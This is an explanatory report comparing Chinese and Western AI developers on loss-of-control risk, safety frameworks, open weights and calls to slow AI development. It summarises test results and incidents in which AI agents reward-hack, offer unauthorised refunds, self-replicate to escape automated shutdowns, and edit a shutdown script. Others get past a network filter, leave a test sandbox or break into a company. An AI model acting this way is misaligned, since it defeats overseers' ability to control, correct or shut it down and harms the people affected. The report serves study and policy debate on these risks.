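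Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president of the financial technology company Ant Group, said in December 2023 that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Outsiders could not verify this, and "ethics" may include a lot of work on content. The claim is partly supported by an international standard for testing the security of large language models, published in April 2024, most of which Ant's employees wrote. Baidu, Tencent, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that helped to write or review that standard and a companion one. The companion standard includes five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system does more than its users intended.

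### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which includes much of what the AIIA commitments leave out. The framework covers misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks to society. It sets out a process in which developers identify risks and set thresholds, then analyse, evaluate and reduce the risks, with governance throughout.

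They use two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is acquiring a dangerous ability. A red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. The two lines divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red | Strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use it |
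| Red | Past the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

Evaluators classify a model by looking at where it will run, the source of the threat, and the abilities that would make the harm possible. A model that is good at breaking into computers presents a smaller risk in a sealed laboratory with a few trained testers than it does with internet access and a million anonymous users. For loss of control, the source of the threat is the model itself, so limiting access to approved users would not help much.

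Unlike the laboratory's earlier AI-45° Law, developers can use the framework to determine when a model is too dangerous to use, provided that the tests can detect the dangerous ability. A model that should be rated yellow or red would be rated green if it recognised the tests and hid its abilities.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied the lines in tests of leading Chinese and American models, but the results do not commit the developers to anything. If the laboratory put a DeepSeek or Alibaba model in the red zone, neither it nor Concordia could order the company to suspend work. The framework would bind a company only if the company adopted it as its own policy or a regulator turned it into a rule. Zhou Bowen, who leads the laboratory and chairs a standards group, is well placed to propose such a rule.

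### Open weights

Several of these companies release their models' weights, and DeepSeek has made this a principle. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them with almost no conditions. Liang told investors that openness was the company's original intent, while Zhipu seemed to have been forced into it. The Standard reports that DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open too.

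Liang's own reasons for releasing model weights are mainly his vision for the company and its commercial prospects, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. Outsiders can study an open-weight model far more closely than one they can only send questions to. For example, the Shanghai researchers who tested models for self-consciousness could read and alter the models' internal activity because they had the weights. Independent testers can also check a developer's claims without its permission.

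Defenders can also adapt an open-weight model. A hospital could train one to spot attacks on its network, run it on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. No foreign company or government could switch it off. Releasing weights openly also spreads the benefits of AI and makes it harder for one developer to hold decisive power. This appeals to people who worry more about a monopoly than about an accident.

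The counterargument is that attackers can adapt the model too, and that removing safeguards takes much less work than building them. DeepSeek conceded this in *Nature*. Its best safety rating also depended on the risk control system that screens conversations on its own service. Someone who downloads R1 gets only the model and can choose not to add a filter.

A developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model. If DeepSeek finds a serious flaw in a model that runs only on its servers, it can withdraw the model the same day. If the model is open-weight, DeepSeek can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. Attackers will keep using the flawed version even though careful users will switch.

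DeepSeek's pricing weakens this objection for ordinary customers. Liang says other companies can't profit from hosting DeepSeek's models at its prices. If he is right, most people will use DeepSeek's own service, where the filter works and the company can withdraw a model. But a criminal who wants a model without safeguards doesn't need to profit from hosting it.

Open weights would also make an escape easier. To run elsewhere, an agent based on an open-weight model could download its weights like anyone else, while one based on a closed model would have to steal weights that developers can guard closely. The open-weight agent would still need computers to run on, so securing idle servers and monitoring who rents large amounts of computing power would become more important.

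The balance between the benefits and risks of open-weight models depends on the danger. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair software flaws, though attackers may exploit them first. Protecting people from a pathogen designed with a model's help is much harder. The argument that open weights let researchers inspect models is strongest for loss of control, because researchers who can see inside a model may learn to detect deception. But it assumes that they learn this before someone releases a model capable of escaping.

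So far, Chinese open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, which gives defenders some months to prepare for what the next open release will be able to do. Defenders would lose that time if DeepSeek caught up and published its strongest model immediately. DeepSeek could still give them time to prepare by offering them access before release, and the London declaration proposed a delay before release that would allow for this.

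A rule could also make developers pay for harm that they should have foreseen. But proposals that experts drafted for a Chinese AI law in 2023 and 2024 included exemptions from liability for open-source AI. An exemption makes sense for a student who publishes a small model for free, but less sense for DeepSeek, which investors recently valued at about $52 billion.

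## How Chinese developers compare with Western ones

The forum commenter who summarised the National Business Daily article in April 2023 also thought that Chinese AI companies would at first resemble Meta. Microsoft's partner OpenAI and Google's partner Anthropic at least talked about AI takeover, but Meta did not officially acknowledge the risk. The closest thing it had to a policy was a tweet in which its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had warned of takeover for years, that takeover was a fantasy.

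### The comparison in 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not sign it. The three Chinese signatories at its launch were all academics. The Chinese executives who had responded to that March's open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, talked about productivity and competition, not about losing control of AI.

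But LeCun publicly argued that the danger was imaginary, while most Chinese companies did not discuss it. A company that has said nothing can change its position more easily, and within weeks of the forum comment Robin Li of Baidu was warning about loss of control.

The commenter expected that as Chinese companies' systems approached GPT-3 and GPT-4, some of the people involved would realise they might be creating autonomous beings able to equal or surpass any human, and would take public positions on it. This has partly happened. Eddie Wu of Alibaba wants superintelligence, Zhipu's leaders have signed warnings, and DeepSeek's engineers call their agents untrustworthy. The commenter also imagined a vigorous debate over whether to create artificial persons at all and whether they should have citizens' rights, but Chinese developers don't seem to have started one.

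### What the Western companies say

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frontier safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety.

Anthropic is the most explicit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists losing control of AI systems as a serious risk, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He thinks Anthropic should still build frontier AI, because abstaining would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

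OpenAI puts more weight on governments. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. The company also believes AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it.

Google DeepMind's framework covers models that manipulate people, are misaligned, or are used only within the company. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside the company can halt a release without the executives' consent.

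xAI, Elon Musk's company, named loss of control as one of two main kinds of risk in its framework of August 2025, the other being malicious use. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

Meta has changed the most. Its first framework, in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. LeCun has since left the company. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with strong threat analysis and provisions on loss of control, though it noted that Meta does not disclose its thresholds.

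Zuckerberg still does not want the industry to slow down. On 15 September 2026 he implied that a slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals. However, it protects people only from that model, and a company that frequently delays its models will lose customers to companies that don't.

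Meta's position in 2026 is therefore close to that of Chinese regulators, who hold that AI could escape control and that developers can manage the danger while they keep building. The commenter's comparison now describes attitudes more accurately than it did in 2023, but it describes what companies publish less accurately, since Meta has a framework and the leading Chinese developers do not.

### Pledges and pauses

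Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if competitors did not. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to *consider* pausing, depending on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

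In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, provided that several leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. Neither offered to go first. A company that stops alone falls behind without making its rivals any safer, which is a serious reason for the condition, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

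OpenAI and Anthropic both later paused some of their work after their own agents misbehaved. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This is the kind of training in which DeepSeek's agents learned to cheat. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

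In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

These pauses were narrower than the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Still, they show that a developer can stop some work for safety without an international agreement. No Chinese developer has announced a similar pause, though outsiders could not tell if one had paused quietly, as DeepSeek may have done while it repaired its sandboxes.

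### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, employees of the main American developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list saved that day by an internet user shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

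Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI may soon do most AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone.

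Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, three years after LeCun's tweet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the American blogger thezvi reproduces rough estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed the letter, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The estimates are about 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. xAI was the only leading American developer conspicuously missing from the signatories.

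Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been too weak to do much damage, he feared a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

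He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and OpenAI soon followed.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
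- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Amodei acknowledges that, in the second step, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, as Hu Xijin repeats, American companies can't slow down for that long without falling behind. They would need either a longer lead, which is why Amodei wants tighter chip controls, or an agreement with China, which chip controls make harder to reach.

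In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that several people she met on a visit to Washington wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big. She suspects that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any slowdown. This is a strong criticism, because the condition can never be met if nobody says how big the lead must be. Amodei could answer the criticism by giving a number.

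Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific about laws. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general slowdown at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits are close to the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval and help. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

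Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets them see everything an employee could, partly to protect trade secrets. CNA notes that China has not proposed embedded evaluators and relies instead on developers' obligations, official standards, security assessments and outside testing.

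### The developers side by side

The table compares what the companies had published or said by December 2026. "Tests" means published test results on loss of control, such as whether a model deceives its testers or evades limits. "Not found" means only that no public evidence turned up.

| Developer | Names loss of control in its own documents | Frontier safety framework | Publishes tests for it | Supports slowing down |
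|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as misalignment | Yes | Yes, in less detail | Its chief executive does |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not found | Its chief executive does not |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | In part | Its chief executive does |
| Alibaba | Misbehaving agents | Not found | In part | Not found |
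| Baidu | Not found; its head did in a speech | Not found | Not found | Against a pause in 2023 |
| DeepSeek | Misbehaving agents | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Moonshot AI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Tencent | Alignment, in a 2024 report | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not found; its leaders signed warnings | Not found | Not found | Not found |

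Some of these entries overstate support for the plan. Musk's support consists only of the words "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly does not count as a full endorsement. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also backed Amodei.

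Chinese and Western developers differ most clearly in the column on tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch.

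The percentage exaggerates the problem. Arab48 (2026), in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* ("A disclosure gap in China's AI safety tests"), explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes. A company that released one model in ten sizes and tested only the largest would score 10%. There is also no American figure to compare it with. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding depends less on the counting method.

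### The AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell, then graded the companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

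The table gives the overall grades and four of the six areas. The grades for December 2025 come from the previous edition.

| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
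| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The institute also gives OpenAI a C+ in its text, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 points at which a C+ begins.

In December 2025 Meta had the same overall grade as Zhipu and DeepSeek. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, grouped it with DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst marks for existential safety. On this measure the forum comment was still accurate more than two years later. By July 2026 Meta had pulled ahead, mostly by publishing more about its tests and framework, but it still failed on existential safety, as did all three Chinese companies.

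One objection to the index is that it rewards Western forms of disclosure. Companies gain credit for reporting to the G7, which China does not belong to, for signing a European Union code, for publishing a whistleblowing policy and for answering the institute's questionnaire. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer it. A developer that privately gave the CAC a thorough test report would get little credit for the tests. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised, so the institute is grading companies partly on whether they agree with it.

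The grades partly support the objection. In the "current harms" category, safety benchmark results count heavily, so a company's grade depends less on what it chooses to publish. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher there than Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek matched Meta. The institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing companies that disclose little from those that do little safety work.

But the objection doesn't explain everything. The institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits. It says that the ratings of all three largely reflect those regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so their grades might have been lower without them. The company that came last, Mistral, is French. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the results of tests for dangerous capabilities in other companies' models, so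 the practice is not uniquely Western.

The experts criticized the Chinese companies most harshly for leaving existential safety entirely to the government, which they called "complete passivity". A Chinese executive might reply that elected or appointed officials should decide such things, and OpenAI says something similar about democracies. That reply would be stronger if Chinese law already imposed duties that depend on how capable a model is, but it does not yet do so.

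### Who raises the alarm

In America, warnings about AI now come largely from people who build the models. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Two years later, the companies' chief executives and chief scientists were giving similar warnings. According to Axios, company founders increasingly champion a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres.

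In China, senior academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan still lead the discussion of AI safety. The staff of Chinese developers have not published a letter like "Pacing the Frontier". Engineers at DeepSeek may be just as worried as their Western counterparts, but Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblowing policy. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Zhipu published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

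American federal law has no general requirement to tell the public about such incidents either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins voluntarily. The difference in disclosure is therefore partly one of custom, and could change faster than a difference in law.

The American warnings are stronger evidence in one respect, because the signatories have worked with models that outsiders have not seen. Unlike Yao's warnings, however, they raise a conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself.

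Americans also argue about this more openly. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the staff letter played down the chance that AI will kill everyone, while Trump rejected a slowdown altogether. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had by December put forward three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

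Chinese participants in the AI debate argue more openly with Americans than with each other. When Hu Xijin disagreed with people in Chinese technology circles about Amodei's motives, he did not name them. Zhu Songchun has expressed doubts about language models and Zeng Yi has warned about superintelligence, but the two rarely respond to each other publicly.

### Intuitions about machine minds

LeCun ("fantasy") and the Chinese academic ("speed of light") both made confident claims but gave little evidence for them. This fits the forum commenter's view that researchers in both countries were relying on intuition.

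Amodei's view of the 2023 pause also resembles that of the Chinese sceptics. He says it made "little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The academics in National Business Daily also thought GPT-4 too primitive to be dangerous, but they would worry only once models became self-aware, and nobody can say whether that has happened. Amodei's criterion was a set of abilities that engineers can test, and he would say models now have them.

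People in both China and the United States sometimes describe agents as if they had motives. Amodei calls the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Hu thinks American AI gets bored, and TC260 warns that an agent may form an intention to attack.

Chinese and American engineers agree more closely when they discuss AI behaviour without attributing minds to it. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the July break-in. Colville reports that in June Alibaba's Qwen team had called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

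## How near the danger is: what tests of Chinese models show

Eric Xu of Huawei suspects that Chinese models are still too weak to show the dangers American developers describe. If he is right, tests should find that Chinese models are well behind in the abilities they would need to escape, and that they seldom get around controls. The scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines would expect such behaviour to appear in models behind the frontier and to become more serious as models improve. Regulators are counting on testers to find faults while developers can still correct them. If Zhu Songchun is right that language models mostly imitate text, they should do well on short, familiar tasks and fail at long ones in unfamiliar surroundings.

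### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber skills, reports that two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

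Neither figure measures the gap between China and the United States. Epoch compares open models with closed ones from any country, and some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-max, are closed. AISI's figure covers only one skill, and the lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on cyber tasks, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

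These estimates also leave out models that outsiders cannot use. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a Chinese model four months behind the released version is seven months behind what the company's own engineers have. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leader improves. A developer that stayed 8 points behind would go from four months behind to eight if American progress slowed by half.

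AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, partly on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not complete the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

So Xu is right that Chinese models are behind, at least on cyber tasks, but the lag gives little time to prepare. By AISI's estimate, Chinese open-weight models will match the agents of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027, only a month later than the figure Hu Xijin repeats implies. They may take longer if those agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released.

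### How Shanghai AI Laboratory looks for danger

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, its first results under the framework of yellow and red lines that it wrote with Concordia AI. The paper covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

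Evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a line by considering its test score, where it will run and what would cause the harm. Two careful teams could therefore put the same model in different zones even if they agree on its score.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas in February, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. They chose 13 models available by the end of January. Eight are Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and five are American, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek is not on this list, though its models appear in some of the tests. They did not run every test on every model. The results below are rates and scores rather than zones.

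The laboratory has state backing, and its head, Zhou Bowen, is a co-author. But the results do not make Chinese models look good, so the team is unlikely to have adjusted them to please anyone.

### Breaking into computers

For the cyber tests, the team gave agents 32 environments of four kinds:

- 17 had a single flaw on a single machine.
- Seven had several machines, usually including some without a flaw.
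- Five required the agent to break into one machine in order to reach the next.
- Three had an up-to-date firewall.

An agent passed if it succeeded in at least one of five attempts. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four kinds at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

The two best American models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.335) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (0.280), scored higher than every Chinese model. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. ByteDance's Doubao (0.170) and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 (0.166) were slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro (0.161), and xAI's Grok 4 came last with 0.012.

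Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table shows one success in three each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, but both stay ahead of Qwen3-max.

The rule of five attempts makes unreliable agents look capable. An agent that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, which counts as a pass. This is a fair way to measure the danger from a criminal, who can keep trying, but it is less useful for judging whether an agent could carry out a long plan in which every step has to work.

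Agents did worse when some machines had no flaw, because they had trouble telling which ones were worth attacking. None completed the longest challenge, which required crossing from one network into another. Claude and Gemini got into the first machine but no further. This is what you would expect from Zhu's criticism of language models, but it was a poor guide to the rest of the year, since OpenAI's agents broke into a real company less than six months after the team stopped adding models.

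### Agents that pick up bad habits

Other results in the same report depend less on how capable a model is. In one experiment, agents kept a memory of past actions that had earned good feedback and consulted it when making new decisions. The researchers tested 11 models this way on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, ten of the models did nothing unsafe without the memory, but ten of the 11 acted unsafely in at least 90% of cases when they had it, for example by offering unauthorised refunds.

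Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, taking no unsafe action in any of the four fields. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did as badly as the Chinese models in customer service. Each field had only about ten cases, and another AI model judged which actions were unsafe, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Still, a change from none in ten to nine or ten in ten is too large to be chance, and it is a clear case of reward hacking.

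A second experiment covered 371 cases in which agents looking for useful software on the code-sharing site GitHub found projects that contained malicious code. The researchers then repeated the test after reminding the agents that outside code might be unsafe. The table shows how often each agent used the malicious project.

| Model | Developer | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
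| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 93.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 82.1% | 65.5% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | ByteDance | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 89.0% | 89.2% |

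Before the reminder, Chinese and American models used the malicious code about equally often. Afterwards, three of the four American models mostly stopped, while every Chinese model still used it in at least 60% of cases. This is not the loss of human control that worries Andrew Yao, since a person planted the code. But the experiment shows that a less capable model is not necessarily safer. If Chinese developers speed up to feel the risks, as Xu suggested, they will do so with agents that are worse at following a safety instruction.

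A developer can also make a model dishonest by accident. The researchers retrained four open-weight models, three of them Chinese, on ordinary instructions mixed with wrong medical answers. They compared each model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. When only 1% of the training examples were wrong, the rate of dishonest answers rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it on carelessly chosen data could make the same mistake.

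One experiment supports Xu's view that some risks appear only above a certain level of capability. For 48 hours, agents read and posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could edit the file containing their basic instructions. The weaker models did not change the file, but more capable ones rewrote it, especially MiniMax-M2.1.

When the team gave MiniMax's rewritten file to four models, all of them fell for fewer attacks that hide instructions in web pages. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell for four out of 30 instead of seven. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the unusual amount of discussion about security on Moltbook, so two days on a different site might have had a worse effect.

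Other Chinese groups run tests too. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which lists Zeng Yi as last author, proposes another way to evaluate frontier risks. Concordia AI monitors frontier models by scoring both their dangerous abilities and their safeguards. Scoring both is worthwhile because, in the GitHub results, models that were equally careless at first responded very differently to the same warning.

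In November 2026 Concordia also published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Zhipu (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three people from Zhipu contributed to it. If Zhipu adopted the framework as its own policy, it would be the first of the leading Chinese developers to have a frontier safety framework, but helping to write it does not oblige the company to follow it.

### The claim that AI had crossed the line on self-replication

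In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had passed a red line by copying themselves without human help. Anyone could download the models they tested. Nine months earlier, scientists in Beijing had listed self-replication among the things that AI must never be able to do.

Critics replied that a model can copy itself in a prepared test much more easily than it could survive outside one. In a test, the model's files are within reach, a suitable machine is ready, and nobody is trying to stop it. Outside the test, it would have to move very large files without anyone noticing, find powerful computers, pay for or steal access to them, and replace its copies faster than engineers deleted them.

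That last condition matters most. Suppose an AI system starts with 100 copies, and each makes an average of 0.8 new ones before engineers delete it. After ten rounds about 11 copies are left, and soon there will be none. If the average is 1.2, there are about 620 copies instead. A test of whether a model can copy itself once does not show which of these would happen.

The critics were right that the tests did not show an imminent danger. But the Beijing rule concerns what a model is able to do, so on a strict reading, a model that copied itself even in a prepared test broke it. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also considers the environment a model operates in, put no model in its red zone for self-replication.

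Its first round of tests measured whether agents copied themselves when asked to keep an online service running as demand rose. Larger models in the same family tended to be riskier, but some highly capable models stayed within the limits. The threat of a shutdown led some agents to try to copy themselves even though their instructions prohibited it.

For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues made the threat permanent. An agent had to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies. Starting more copies in the same place would not help, because the process would shut those down too. The agent could succeed only by setting up a separate service that the process did not cover.

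The team tested 21 versions of 18 models, running three of the models both with and without written reasoning. The agent started at least one new copy in 18 versions, but it ever escaped the shutdowns in only seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning escaped in 70% of runs, and DeepSeek-V3 came second with 50%. DeepSeek-V3 also made more than three copies in 80% of runs, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, never escaped.

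The researchers had told these agents to keep the service running, and copying themselves was a way to do that, so doing it required no will to live. The hospital agent likewise had a reason to edit a shutdown script. The agents had access to the cluster of computers and a ready-made copy of their own software, so the test is weak evidence of whether they could manage the harder steps on the critics' list. None of the models was newer than May 2025, and today's models might do better.

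A DeepSeek model from March 2025 was more successful than most of the American models, which counts against the view that Chinese models are too weak to show such behaviour.

In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a test environment that ran on AISI's benchmark software. The American company Frontier Security ran the test, as Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* makes clear, although NDTV's wording can suggest that AISI did. According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the model did not try to break into other companies' websites, as some American models had. That makes the incident much less serious than the one at Hugging Face. But OpenAI could pause work on its own agents afterwards, while Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights.

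### Self-improvement under other names

The Shanghai tests do not measure how much of a company's research AI already does. Their "uncontrolled AI research" category covers agents that deceive their developers or pick up bad habits, so a company could automate most of its research and still do well in that category.

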